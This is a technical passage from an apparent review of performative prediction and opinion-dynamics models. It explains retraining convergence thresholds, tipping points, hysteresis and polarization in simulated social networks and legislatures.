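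A system can settle slowly even when its feedback loop is weak. The basic theory assumes that a model always produces the same data, regardless of earlier models, but people remember earlier recommendations. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes an extension in which each round's data are a mixture of the previous round's data and the response to the current model. If the response makes up 10% of the mixture and the sensitivity is 0.5, each round removes only 5% of the error, so halving the error takes 14 rounds. It takes just as long without memory at a sensitivity of 0.95, but the predictions then settle at 20 instead of 2. In this example, memory slows settling but doesn't change the threshold.

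### The convergence theorem

For models with many parameters, the theorem needs two properties of the loss. Strong convexity is a lower limit on how fast the slope of the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Smoothness is an upper limit on how fast the slope changes when the data or the parameters change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the sensitivity is below the ratio of strong convexity to smoothness, retraining converges to a unique stable point $\theta^*$ from any start, and that

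$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\| \;\le\; \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{smoothness}}{\text{strong convexity}}\;\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|$$

The fraction is an upper limit on the loop gain. For half the squared error, smoothness and strong convexity are both 1, so the threshold is a sensitivity of 1, as in the table.

The proof compares two models, A and B, that lie a distance $d$ apart.

1. Their data differ by at most the sensitivity times $d$.
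2. Retraining on B's data gives a new model at which the average slope of the loss is zero on B's data. On A's data, the slope at that same model can be at most smoothness times sensitivity times $d$.
3. Strong convexity makes the slope on A's data grow with distance from the model that is best for A's data. A small slope therefore means a short distance, and the two retrained models lie no further apart than the fraction above times $d$.

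If the fraction is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. There is then only one fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

This also means that the system cannot tip while it is below the threshold. The loop can still amplify an outside push, by up to twenty times at a gain of 0.95, but the stable point moves continuously and returns to its original position when the push ends.

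### How sharp the threshold is

Perdomo and colleagues also constructed examples in which one of the assumptions doesn't hold and retraining fails to settle. In one of them, the loss is proportional to the outcome times the model's only parameter, which must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome is a small multiple of the parameter's previous value. Because the loss has no curvature, the best choice is always the end of the interval whose sign is opposite to the outcome's. The parameter therefore jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weak its influence on the data.

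Taking smaller steps does not change the threshold either. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) studies gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters toward a lower loss instead of refitting them completely. Gradient descent converges below the same ratio, but at or above it, gradient descent fails for some problems with any sequence of step sizes. Rescaling the parameters does not change this condition.

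In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed that above the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model is in general PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, and nobody expects an efficient algorithm for either problem. The margin above 1 at which the problem becomes hard shrinks as the required precision increases. The result holds even for a squared loss and a linear response, if each parameter has to stay within an interval.

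These are worst-case results. They guarantee that retraining converges for every problem below the threshold and fails to converge for some problems above it, so a particular system above it may still settle. Suppose that the mean of the data is $1.5\tanh(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the last prediction. The sensitivity is 1.5, yet retraining settles at 1.29 or −1.29, depending on where it starts. These are the resting opinions of the one-line equation from the first section, with damping at 1 and reinforcement at 1.5. Above the threshold, this system is no longer guaranteed to have a single stable point, and tipping becomes possible once there is a second. If a constant push is added, the second stable point appears only at a sensitivity further above the threshold, as it does in that equation.

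### Can engineers damp the retraining?

The theorem doesn't depend on the direction of the response, but the direction affects how well a remedy works. If the mean is a constant minus 1.05 times the last prediction, as in a strong version of the traffic example, plain retraining overshoots by a little more each time. Retraining on the average of all rounds so far removes 97% of the error in two rounds. If the response is plus 1.05, the same averaging only slows the growth of the error, which first doubles after about 600,000 rounds instead of about 14 with plain retraining. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems, and can make it converge faster than the best possible rate for standard retraining.

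A penalty on large parameters damps the system by adding strong convexity. In the one-number example with a sensitivity of 1.05, a penalty of 0.1 times half the squared prediction lowers the gain to about 0.95. The penalty makes the prediction converge, but to 20 rather than −20, the only fixed point without the penalty. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization of this kind can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

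*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) makes a more hopeful case for penalties. It proves that if even a small part of the signal is stable, suitably penalized retraining converges to the direction of that part, even when feedback is strong. In the example, the stable part is the constant 1, which has the same sign as 20. The paper also shows that two consecutive updates are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. At a sensitivity of 1.05, the unpenalized predictions begin 0, 1, 2.05. The second step is 1.05 times the first, which gives the sensitivity and therefore the fixed point, −20. On a real platform, noise and outside events would also change the size of the steps, so it would be hard to tell a sensitivity of 0.95 from one of 1.05.

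### Responses that jump

Sensitivity is finite only if a small change in the model causes a small change in the data. Decisions with a cutoff violate this condition. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, which give help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating therefore jumps at the cutoff. A feed that shows only its five highest-scoring items also has a cutoff.

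Farina and Perdomo discuss an example from Perdomo and colleagues in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. A system that predicts 0 observes 1, retrains to predict 1, and then observes 0. This cycle never ends, because no stable point exists. Each new model fits the latest data perfectly but is as wrong as it can be once it is deployed. In the 1950s, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that some published prediction will come true if outcomes depend continuously on predictions. That guarantee doesn't apply here because the outcome jumps when the prediction crosses one half.

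The alternation occurs only when the response contradicts the prediction. A discontinuous response can also make retraining settle. If the outcome is instead 1 when the prediction is above one half and 0 otherwise, 0 and 1 are both stable points. Retraining reaches one of them in a single round and stays there, and the first prediction determines which one.

### What online algorithms still guarantee

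The alternating system does much better if it retrains on all past data. Starting from 0, its predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, ..., approaching one half. Its squared error approaches 1/4 per round, compared with 1 per round when it retrains on only the latest data.

Farina and Perdomo turned this into a general theorem about no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds comes arbitrarily close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If a platform runs such an algorithm and then picks one of the resulting models at random for each prediction, the mixture is approximately stable. This means that no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. The theorem requires a bounded loss but assumes nothing about how people respond, so it holds even when their responses jump or are far more sensitive than the threshold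 allows. The hardness result doesn't apply here because it concerns single models.

This guarantee is weaker than the one below the threshold, where retraining halves the remaining error every fixed number of rounds. For gradient descent on a convex loss, Farina and Perdomo's bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. More importantly, the bound does not guarantee that the individual models converge.

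Farina and Perdomo conclude that common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. This is right if "runaway" means that engineers keep replacing models that no longer fit, but it doesn't mean that users stop changing. The paper also covers systems with memory, using music recommendation as its example, where the data may depend in any way on every model deployed so far. For these systems, the theorem guarantees only that no fixed model would have predicted much better on average over the whole period. A listener's taste could drift throughout that period and the guarantee would still hold.

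### Does the theorem cover real recommenders?

Kalimeris and colleagues objected in 2021 that many real recommenders, including those based on matrix factorization, do not meet the requirements of this theory. In their own model of such a system, the only fixed point is unstable. The model clearly violates at least one requirement, because it uses the logistic loss. This loss flattens out as scores grow, so its curvature has no positive lower bound. If a system learns the features of users and items together, its loss is not even convex, because its predictions depend on products of parameters.

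*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) relaxes one requirement for convergence. Its theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex in the model's predictions rather than its parameters, which squared error satisfies even for a neural network. However, the theorem measures changes in the data by the chi-squared divergence, which is infinite if a new model produces data that were impossible under the old one. A recommender that shows only its top items would often make the divergence infinite when its ranking changes, while one that gives every item some chance of appearing could keep it finite. Such exploration might therefore help the theorem apply to a recommender, though the paper's experiments used simulated loan applications, not recommendations.

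To guarantee convergence to a single stable model, the theorem also requires that averaging the predictions of any two possible models always gives the predictions of another possible model. Matrix factorization with a fixed number of features doesn't meet this condition, because the average of two such models may need twice as many features. Under a stricter limit on the gain, Mofakhami and colleagues still prove convergence to a neighborhood of a stable solution. The size of that neighborhood depends on how well the available models can approximate the ideal one.

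Farina and Perdomo's theorem covers the logistic loss directly if the user's features have an upper limit and the item features are fixed, as they are in the model of Kalimeris and colleagues. That answers the objection only for mixtures of models, not for systems that learn both sets of features. The upper limit also changes the problem, because the instability Kalimeris and colleagues found is that the features grow forever.

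### Stable points that are bad for users

With such a limit, convergence may mean little. Take the single-item example from the previous section, with a user of sensitivity 0.5, and suppose engineers cap the score at 2. The user's preference always stays above the prediction, so the score climbs to the cap and remains there. The capped model is performatively stable, but the predicted chance of liking the item has risen from 57% to 88%, the highest value the cap allows.

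Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers an "apt metaphor for stable points". They mean that the data a stable model receives never contradict it, not that people mostly meet opinions like their own. This can happen because the model has learned what people want or because people have adapted to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first way of achieving a low loss "learning" and the second "steering".

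Aiming for the optimal point still leaves an incentive to steer. In a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues, the prediction influences the chance of heads. With one choice of numbers, the model predicts heads with probability $0.5+\theta$, and the true probability is $0.6+0.3\,\theta$. The stable model predicts 64% and is correct. The optimal model predicts 75%, while the true chance given that prediction is 67.5%. But its average squared error is lower, at 0.225 compared with 0.230, because its prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A recommender trained to minimize its error in this sense would be rewarded for making its users more predictable.

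Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when sensitivity is low and the loss is strongly convex. This limits how much more prediction error a stable model can have than an optimal one. The limit is looser at higher sensitivities, and Farina and Perdomo point to worst cases in which stable solutions have the highest possible loss.

A model can predict without error and still harm users. In the lock-in example above, suppose the model predicts whether a user will take a useful course, and the platform promotes the course only if the prediction is above one half. At one stable point the user sees the course and takes it, while at the other the user never hears of it and so doesn't take it. Both models predict without error and both are optimal, so the loss does not favor the first.

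## When does a group of users leave consensus?

In most of the models described so far, users never hear from one another. On social media they do, and this creates another feedback loop, in which one person's opinion shifts other people's opinions, which in turn strengthen that person's own. This loop can move a group out of consensus even without a recommender, though a platform still influences how often people interact and with whom.

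*Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks* (Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2019) simulates this loop for 1,000 users who discuss one issue. The model is useful because it separates the question of whether the group leaves a neutral consensus from the question of whether it then moves to one side together or splits into two camps.

### How opinions move

Each user's opinion is a number without an upper or lower limit. Zero is neutral, the sign shows the side, and the size shows the strength of the conviction. The opinion of user $i$ changes at the rate

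$$\dot{x}_i = -x_i + K\sum_{j} A_{ij}(t)\,\tanh(C\,x_j)$$

The damping term $-x_i$ pulls each opinion toward neutral, so a user who hears from nobody loses about 63% of their opinion per unit of time. In the other term, $A_{ij}(t)$ is 1 if user $j$ influences user $i$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $K$ is the interaction strength, which is the same for everyone. The function tanh caps the influence of extreme opinions.

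$C$ is the controversialness of the issue, which determines how strongly people with moderate opinions influence others. Someone with an opinion of 0.2 exerts 1% of the maximum influence when $C$ is 0.05 and 54% when $C$ is 3.

In this reinforcement model, two people on the same side make each other more extreme, while two people on opposite sides pull each other toward neutral.

A separate process generates the contacts. Each user has a fixed activity, the probability of becoming active in a given time step. Activities follow a power law between 0.01 and 1. About half of all users have an activity below 0.02, while roughly seven in a thousand are active more than half the time. An active user contacts ten others and influences them. Each of the ten influences the user in return with a probability of 0.5, called the reciprocity. A hundred times per unit of time, the model deletes these contacts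 and draws new ones, on the assumption that opinions change much more slowly than online contacts.

### The critical controversialness

Suppose for now that active users choose their contacts at random. The threshold then follows in four steps.

1. User $j$ influences user $i$ if $j$ contacts $i$, or if $i$ contacts $j$ and $j$ responds. In a group of $N$ users, the chance of this in one time step is $(m/N)(a_j + r\,a_i)$, where $m$ is the number of contacts per activation, $r$ is the reciprocity, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two users' activities.
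2. Because contacts change so quickly, each user in effect feels the average influence of everybody else. Replacing the individual activities with their mean, $\bar a$, turns the chance into $(m/N)(1+r)\,\bar a$. Physicists call this kind of averaging a mean-field approximation.
3. If everyone holds about the same opinion $x$, it changes at the rate $-x + (1+r)\,K m \bar a\,\tanh(Cx)$.
4. Near neutral, $\tanh(Cx)$ is almost equal to $Cx$, so the loop gain is $C\,(1+r)\,K m \bar a$.

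Consensus breaks when this gain reaches 1, which gives the critical controversialness:

$$C_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{(1+r)\,K\,m\,\bar a}$$

The power law gives a mean activity of about 0.041. With an interaction strength of 3, ten contacts and a reciprocity of 0.5, the critical controversialness is $1/(1.5 \times 3 \times 10 \times 0.041)$, or about 0.54. Baumann and colleagues simulated one case far below this value and others far above it. At a controversialness of 0.05, the gain is 0.09, and all opinions went to zero. At a controversialness of 3, the gain is 5.5, and opinions moved far outside their starting range of −1 to 1.

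If opinions are measured in units of $1/C$, the equation in step 3 is the one-line equation from the first section, with damping equal to 1 and reinforcement equal to the gain. With random contacts, the group therefore leaves consensus through a pitchfork bifurcation, without a jump. An outside push can still cause jumps above the threshold, as Gajewski, Sienkiewicz and Hołyst (2021) showed for a version of this model in *Transitions between polarisation and radicalisation in a temporal bi-layer echo chambers model*.

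The averaging in step 2 underestimates the gain. Very active users influence more people and also receive more replies, so they amplify a leaning more than an average user would. If the calculation keeps each user's own activity, the threshold for a very large group falls from 0.54 to about 0.36. The simulated cases are far from both values, but the formula would wrongly predict that consensus holds for an issue with a controversialness of 0.45.

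More active users also become more extreme. At a controversialness of 3, nearly all influence is at its cap, and with random contacts a user's opinion settles at a size of about $Km(r\,a_i + \bar a)$, which is 1.4 for the least active users and 16 for the most active.

### One side or two camps

With random contacts, a group in neutral consensus can develop a shared leaning but not a split. If half the group leans one way and half the other, everyone hears equally from both halves, so the influences cancel and damping removes the leanings.

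Homophily prevents this cancellation. In the model, the chance of contacting someone falls with the distance between the two opinions, raised to a power called the homophily exponent. At an exponent of 3, a user is eight times less likely to contact someone who is twice as far away. At an exponent of 0, distance makes no difference. The three main simulations ended like this:

| Controversialness | Homophily exponent | Outcome |
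|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | Neutral consensus |
| 3 | 0 | Everyone radicalizes on one side |
| 3 | 3 | Two opposed camps |

In the simulation with low controversialness, consensus held despite considerable homophily. Controversialness and the other factors in the gain determine whether consensus breaks, and homophily determines which of the two outcomes follows. The group split into two lasting camps even when Baumann and colleagues started it with opinions between −0.1 and 1.9, which put almost everybody on the same side. The homophily exponent combines people's own preference for similar company with the effect of a platform's algorithms, so studying the recommender's effect requires a model that represents it separately.

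The split is metastable, meaning it can last a very long time but not forever. Random variation in who contacts whom eventually moves one camp to the other side, leaving the whole group radicalized in one direction. Baumann and colleagues measured how long this took in groups of 250 users, averaging 1,000 simulations for each setting. The average lifetime of the split grew at least exponentially with the homophily exponent, until the split outlasted any simulation they could run. Stronger homophily prolongs the split because the camps hardly contact each other once they are far apart.

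This relationship doesn't require a threshold, but it could easily appear to have one. Suppose a split's lifetime grew tenfold for each unit increase in the exponent. A split that lasted a month at an exponent of 1 would then last more than eight years at 3. A researcher who watched for one year would see temporary splits at low homophily and apparently permanent ones at high homophily, even though the lifetime increased smoothly.

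In this model, reducing homophily makes the split end sooner, but everyone then radicalizes on the same side instead of returning to neutral. Neutrality becomes stable again only if the gain is lowered by a less controversial issue, weaker influence, fewer contacts or fewer replies.

*Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces* (Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2020) describes homophily as a necessary condition for polarization, which is true in its model but not in models like that of Bizyaeva and colleagues, where people can move away from each other's opinions. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) also includes such repulsion, and its neutral platform reached maximal polarization even though users were no more likely to be connected to people who agreed with them. Gajewski and colleagues found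 that even without repulsion or homophily, two existing groups with opposing opinions can stay apart as long as they influence each other only weakly.

The 2020 paper also extends the model to several topics. If two topics share arguments, as the rights of same-sex couples and of transgender people may, hearing an opinion on one shifts a listener's opinions on both. This divides the critical controversialness by one plus the overlap, which is 0 for unrelated topics and 1 for identical ones. Two topics that overlap fully therefore need only half the controversialness to break consensus. Overlap also aligns opinions, so a person's position on one topic predicts their position on the other. In simulations, opinions aligned even on two unrelated topics when a third topic overlapped with both. Baumann and colleagues compared the model with 67 questions from the 2016 American National Election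 Study, a survey of US voters. They found pairs of questions with little division on either, pairs with division but no alignment, and pairs with both.

### What the match with Twitter data can establish

The original, single-topic model also has an empirical test. Baumann and colleagues compared it with Twitter discussions of abortion (4,130 users), Obamacare (4,828) and gun control (1,838). Each data set covered about a week around an event that had drawn attention to the issue. A user's opinion was the average political leaning of the news sites to which the user had linked. The model reproduced three patterns in the data:

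- Opinions formed two peaks, one on each side of neutral.
- More active users held more extreme opinions.
- Users tended to follow people with opinions like their own, which is what the paper means by an echo chamber.

The match is only qualitative, and Baumann and colleagues used different settings for each pattern. Controversialness was 3 for the first two patterns and 4.5 for the last, interaction strength varied between 2 and 3, and the homophily exponent was 1 or 2. They also had no independent measure of how controversial the issues were.

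The comparison did not test the threshold. All three issues were already known to be controversial, so the data can't show whether groups that discuss milder issues stay near neutral. The data also don't record a group leaving consensus. The comparison shows that reinforcement, unequal activity and homophily are sufficient to produce these patterns, but other mechanisms could have produced them on Twitter.

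This limitation is common in the field. According to *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (2025), researchers who apply opinion models to data often try parameter values until the output resembles the data, and they seldom test predictions about individuals. Parameters can also be hard to recover even when the model is right. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025), a standard statistical method with enough data recovered the distance beyond which people ignore an opinion, but its estimate of how quickly their opinions converge remained biased.

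A stronger test infers the rules of opinion change from observed changes. *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model* (2026) did this with a year of social media data and found that three mechanisms accounted for a substantial part of the observed dynamics. The equivalent test of Baumann and colleagues' model would measure how much a user's opinion moves after the user hears from someone moderate, and whether it moves more on more controversial issues.

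### Extreme sensitivity near the threshold

Baumann and colleagues' threshold is an example of a more general result. In the theory of Bizyaeva and colleagues, interaction strength corresponds to attention, and consensus breaks at the critical level of attention described in the first section. In *Control of Agreement and Disagreement Cascades with Distributed Inputs*, Bizyaeva, Sorochkin and colleagues (2021) proved that in networks with two-way influence, consensus breaks through the continuous form of pitchfork, whether the group moves to one side or divides.

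Near the critical level, very small inputs have large effects. In the one-line equation with damping at 1 and reinforcement at 0.5, a constant push of 0.001 moves the resting opinion from zero to 0.002. With reinforcement at exactly 1, the critical level, the same push moves it to 0.145, about seventy times as far. The response there is proportional to the cube root of the push, so a push a thousand times weaker still has a tenth of the effect. Well above the critical level, small pushes again have little effect. With reinforcement at 1.5, the same push changes the resting opinion of 1.29 by less than 0.002.

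A slight editorial slant could therefore matter most when a group is just about to leave consensus, because it can decide which side the group takes. Its effect also depends on who receives it. When people influence one another positively, each person's input counts in proportion to their eigenvector centrality, a measure that is high for people whose contacts are well connected. In a chain of three people, an input to the middle person counts about 1.4 times as much as the same input to either end. Equal and opposite inputs to the two ends cancel, so together they favor neither side.

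### When strong opinions attract attention

Attention has been constant so far, but Bizyaeva and colleagues also let it rise, up to a limit, with the strength of the opinions a person holds and observes. A stronger opinion then increases attention, which strengthens the opinion further, and this added feedback changes how the group leaves consensus.

The one-line equation can show the effect if reinforcement depends on the opinion. Let damping be 1, and let reinforcement be

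$$g(x) = 0.8 + 0.8\,\frac{x^4}{x^4 + 0.5^4}$$

Reinforcement is then 0.8 at neutral, where it is too weak to sustain an opinion, and approaches 1.6 for strong opinions. A person who starts at neutral and receives a constant push of 0.04 settles at about 0.21. With a push of 0.045, the same person settles at about 1.48. The weak resting opinion disappears in a fold bifurcation at a push of about 0.043. A person who has settled at the strong opinion stays near 1.41 even if the push stops.

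Attention feedback thus creates a threshold for inputs as well as for attention. Small inputs have little lasting effect, while larger ones produce a strong opinion whose size depends little on the input. In a network, this can start a cascade in which people who received no input also adopt strong opinions. Bizyaeva and colleagues derived the condition for a cascade from the inputs and the centrality of those who receive them. Part of the proof depends on a conjecture, but in simulations on several networks, cascades became more common as inputs grew larger or more closely matched people's centrality.

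How far an opinion spreads through a group can depend heavily on which people receive inputs. Franci, Bizyaeva and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and control of agreement and disagreement opinion cascades*, simulated a network of eleven people who influenced one another positively, and gave inputs to only two of them. An input of 0.1 to the two most central people caused a full cascade, in which everyone formed a strong opinion, but an input of 1.0 to the two least central people did not. Some cascades in larger networks were only partial, and some people who had formed an opinion early changed sides or returned to neutral as the cascade spread.

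The Twitter data do not show whether real users behave this way. In the model of Baumann and colleagues, activity is fixed, and active users become extreme because they receive more replies. With attention feedback, holding a strong opinion makes people pay more attention, which could also make them more active. Both explanations fit the finding that active users hold more extreme opinions, but only attention feedback creates a threshold at which a slightly larger input sets off a cascade. Following the same users over time would help distinguish the two explanations by showing whether people become more active before or after their opinions strengthen.

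## Which models jump, and which changes cannot simply be undone?

When contacts are random, a group in the model of Baumann and colleagues leaves consensus smoothly and returns to it once the gain falls again. Attention feedback makes the change a jump instead. So does assuming that people move away from those they disagree with, discount distant views, respond only to several contacts at once, or choose where to take part.

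### Two parties that drive each other apart

Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, simulated a legislature with two parties of 50 members each. Every member has a fixed party and a position between −1 and 1 on each of ten issues. Positions start out random and mostly moderate, so members' views are at first unrelated to their party. Any member can influence any other, and the model contains no recommender.

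At each step, one member reacts to another:

1. The model picks both members at random, regardless of party.
2. It calculates the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a weighted average of their distance on the issues and their party distance, which is 0 within a party and 1 between parties. The weight on party is called party identity.
3. It compares this distance with a limit, which is 1 minus the members' intolerance. Below the limit, the first member is probably attracted to the second, and above it, probably repelled. At the limit, the odds are even.
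4. An attracted member moves part of the way toward the other on all ten issues. A repelled member moves part of the way toward the extreme on the side away from the other. Attraction moves members further if they are close together, and repulsion moves them further if they are far apart.

Macy and colleagues compared runs that started with random positions and runs that started with fully divided parties. At an intolerance of 0.1, divided parties came back together only if party identity was far below the level at which mixed parties split. At an intolerance of 0.3, even a weak party identity split the parties, and once divided they stayed apart even when party identity was zero.

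Varying intolerance instead gave a similar result. With party identity at 0.3, the parties reunited only after intolerance fell far below the level that had split them. With party identity at 0.5, the thresholds for splitting and reuniting were closer together, but polarization was harder to reverse because intolerance had to fall even closer to zero. The thresholds for each parameter depend on the value of the other.

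### Why polarization outlasts its cause

The rule for attraction explains this. In a new legislature, two members are typically about 0.18 apart on the issues. With party identity at 0.5 and intolerance at 0.3, the total distance between members of different parties is about 0.59, and the chance of attraction is 75%. With party identity at zero, the distance falls to 0.18 and the chance rises above 99%, so lowering party identity before the split removes nearly all repulsion.

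After a complete split, members of different parties are 1 apart on the issues and 1 apart by party, so their weighted average distance is 1 whatever the weight. The chance of attraction is therefore 5% whether party identity is 0.5 or zero. Macy and colleagues say that polarization no longer depends on a strong party identity once the parties differ on the issues. At an intolerance of 0.1, the chance of attraction is 27%, which helps explain why recovery is still possible at that level.

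Here, a change is "irreversible" with respect to a particular parameter if the return threshold lies below the lowest value that parameter can take. For example, a legislature that doesn't recover when party identity falls to zero may still recover if its members become more tolerant. Similarly, in the one-line equation, lowering reinforcement can undo a change that remains after the push is removed.

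### When a shared threat fails to unite

Macy and colleagues also tested whether a common threat, such as a pandemic, could reunite the parties. They added an eleventh issue on which all members initially agreed, and varied how much it counted toward the distance between members. They set both intolerance and party identity to 0.5, values at which the legislature polarizes without a threat.

The threat nearly always reunited the parties when the weight was above one critical value, even from near-complete polarization. It almost never did so below a second, lower value, even if it arrived while the parties were still close. Between the two values, the outcome depended on how polarized the legislature already was. At a weight of 0.45, half the runs recovered if the threat arrived when the typical spread of positions on an issue was 0.65.

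A rough calculation shows why this case is so evenly balanced. Suppose one party sits at 0.65 on every issue and the other at −0.65. Without the threat, a member has about a 4% chance of being attracted to someone from the other party. Agreement on the threat shortens the distance between them and raises that chance to about 61%. Each attraction brings the parties closer on the old issues, but each repulsion also makes two members disagree about the threat, which weakens its unifying effect. Chance encounters early on can therefore determine whether attraction or repulsion prevails.

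The probability of failure rose linearly with polarization at the time the threat arrived, but each run ended in either recovery or division. An average over many legislatures would therefore change smoothly even though each one tips.

Macy and colleagues make no claim to predictive accuracy and say that their model has yet to be calibrated, although a press release from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, *The tipping point for legislative polarization* (2021), calls it a predictive model and says that it was "trained using data". An earlier model by Lu, Gao and Szymanski (2019), in *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government*, does have a record of prediction.

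Whether a threat fails to reduce polarization also depends on what polarization consists of in the model. *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* describes it as a coordination problem, in which most people would gain if everyone cooperated across groups but nobody gains by starting alone. Polarization is again easier to enter than to leave, but here an outside event such as a war may enable people to coordinate. In the legislature model, members don't weigh gains, and a threat that matters too little to them becomes another source of disagreement.

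### A recommendation too far ahead of its audience

The broadcast model of Grünter and colleagues does include a recommender, though one that doesn't learn. The platform wants to move everyone to an opinion of 1 and recommends a position between 0 and 1. The nearer this position is to 1, the stronger the recommendation. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their contacts' opinions and their response to the recommendation, which is

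$$u\,e^{-s(u-x)^2}$$

where $u$ is the recommended position, $x$ is the person's current opinion, and $s$ is their sensitivity to disagreement. At a sensitivity of 4, a recommendation 0.5 away from a person's opinion keeps 37% of its effect, and one that is 1 away keeps 2%.

If everybody already agrees with one another, the shared opinion comes to rest where it equals the response. The recommended position itself always satisfies this condition. At a sensitivity of 4, a fold adds two more resting opinions once the recommendation exceeds 0.7835. One is stable and lies far from the target, and the other is unstable and marks the boundary between the two outcomes. Solving the condition gives these values:

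| Recommended position | Stable opinion near the target | Stable opinion far from the target | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | none | none |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

A neutral audience that receives a recommendation of 0.7 eventually adopts it, but if the recommendation is 0.9, the whole audience gets stuck at 0.05. In a simulation of 20 people with scattered starting opinions, the outcome of a 0.9 recommendation also depended on those opinions, and some audiences moved away from the recommendation.

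This fold creates a state where an audience can get stuck, but it doesn't move an audience there. If the platform first broadcasts 0.7, waits for the audience to reach that value, and then switches to 0.9, the audience is already above the boundary and follows. The platform can also free a stuck audience by lowering the recommendation below 0.7835 for long enough. The damage is therefore reversible, but responding to the poor result with an even stronger recommendation would make it worse.

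The trap also depends on how people respond to a recommendation they reject. In this model, their response to a very distant position is close to zero, which pulls them toward neutral. If they instead kept their present opinion to the extent that they rejected the recommendation, the recommended position would be the only shared resting opinion. The audience would approach it very slowly, but there would be no fold.

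Personal recommendations avoid the trap by staying only slightly ahead of each person's current opinion. At a sensitivity of 4, the best recommendation is about 0.35 for someone whose opinion is 0, and about 0.68 for someone whose opinion is 0.5. Grünter and colleagues proved that this policy brings everyone to the target from any starting opinion. The platform must know each person's opinion and how sensitive people are, but if the sensitivity is uncertain, assuming the highest plausible value still works.

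### A lost guarantee is not a tipping point

Grünter and colleagues also proved that every audience ends up at the recommended position if that position is below a certain limit. At a sensitivity of 4, the limit is about 0.58, and the fold is at 0.7835. Between these two values, the guarantee no longer holds, but there is still no second consensus.

The gap comes from the method of proof. The guarantee requires any two opinions to produce responses that are closer together than the opinions are. This holds if the response curve is nowhere steeper than 1. The curve's greatest slope is about 1.72 times the recommended position, so the condition fails for recommendations above 0.58. For a fold, the curve must also touch the line where response equals opinion. At a recommendation of 0.7, the greatest slope is 1.2, so two audiences with slightly different opinions can move apart for a while, but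 both still arrive at 0.7.

An engineer who mistook the limit of the guarantee for the tipping point would give up about a quarter of the range below the fold. The same caution applies to the convergence theorem for retraining. However, Grünter and colleagues have not ruled out every alternative above 0.58. They only conjecture that, if contacts have enough influence relative to the recommendation, people cannot settle into lasting disagreement.

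### Choosing where to take part

A population can also split without anyone changing their opinion. *The social dilemma of online segregation* (Banisch, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) models users with one of two fixed opinions who repeatedly choose a platform, or a community within a larger site, on which to post. Users learn from two rewards, approval and diversity. Approval is higher when more people on the platform share their opinion, and diversity is higher when the two sides are more evenly balanced. The diversity preference, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the diversity reward.

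At a diversity preference of 0.7, a user receives a reward of 0.7 on a perfectly balanced platform but only 0.3 on one where everyone agrees. Everyone would therefore be better off on balanced platforms, but no user has a reason to move first. A user who moves alone to a platform full of opponents receives −0.3, because the opponents' disapproval lowers the reward and one newcomer adds almost no diversity.

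Banisch and colleagues found the following stable outcomes for two platforms:

| Diversity preference | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.64 | Each side on its own platform |
| 0.64 to 0.79 | Separate platforms, or one large mixed platform and a small one-sided one |
| 0.79 to 0.875 | One large mixed platform and a small one-sided one |
| Above 0.875 | Two equally mixed platforms |

In the second range, the outcome depends on history. Banisch and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 1,000 users and five platforms, starting some runs with separated users and others with a large mixed platform. Separation persisted until the diversity preference reached about 0.76, while the mixed platform persisted down to about 0.6.

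The trap depends on how consistently users choose the platform that has rewarded them most. Occasional random choices, a form of exploration by users rather than by a recommender, bring a few opponents to every platform. This makes each platform more diverse, so users lose less by switching. When Banisch and colleagues made choices much more random, the separated state broke down at a lower diversity preference, and the threshold almost disappeared.

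Hysteresis can also make the effect of a temporary intervention last. In the simulations, opening a new platform without a reputation lowered, by about 0.1, the diversity preference needed to escape separation. A small extra reward for whichever side was in the minority there lowered it by a further 0.08, compared with 0.02 when everyone on the platform received the reward. Rewarding the minority for only the first 200 rounds still lowered it by 0.05. The platform then stayed mixed after the rewards ended because a mixed platform was already a stable outcome without them.

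The model has no recommender, and its users have no friends to lose by leaving. Posting takes no effort, and staying silent earns a reward of zero. In *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021) studied how the effort of finding and contacting similar people affects a simulated society. Reducing that effort tipped the society from weak identities and mixed contacts to strong identities and uniform groups. Increasing it again did not readily reverse the change.

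### Persuasion by one contact or by several

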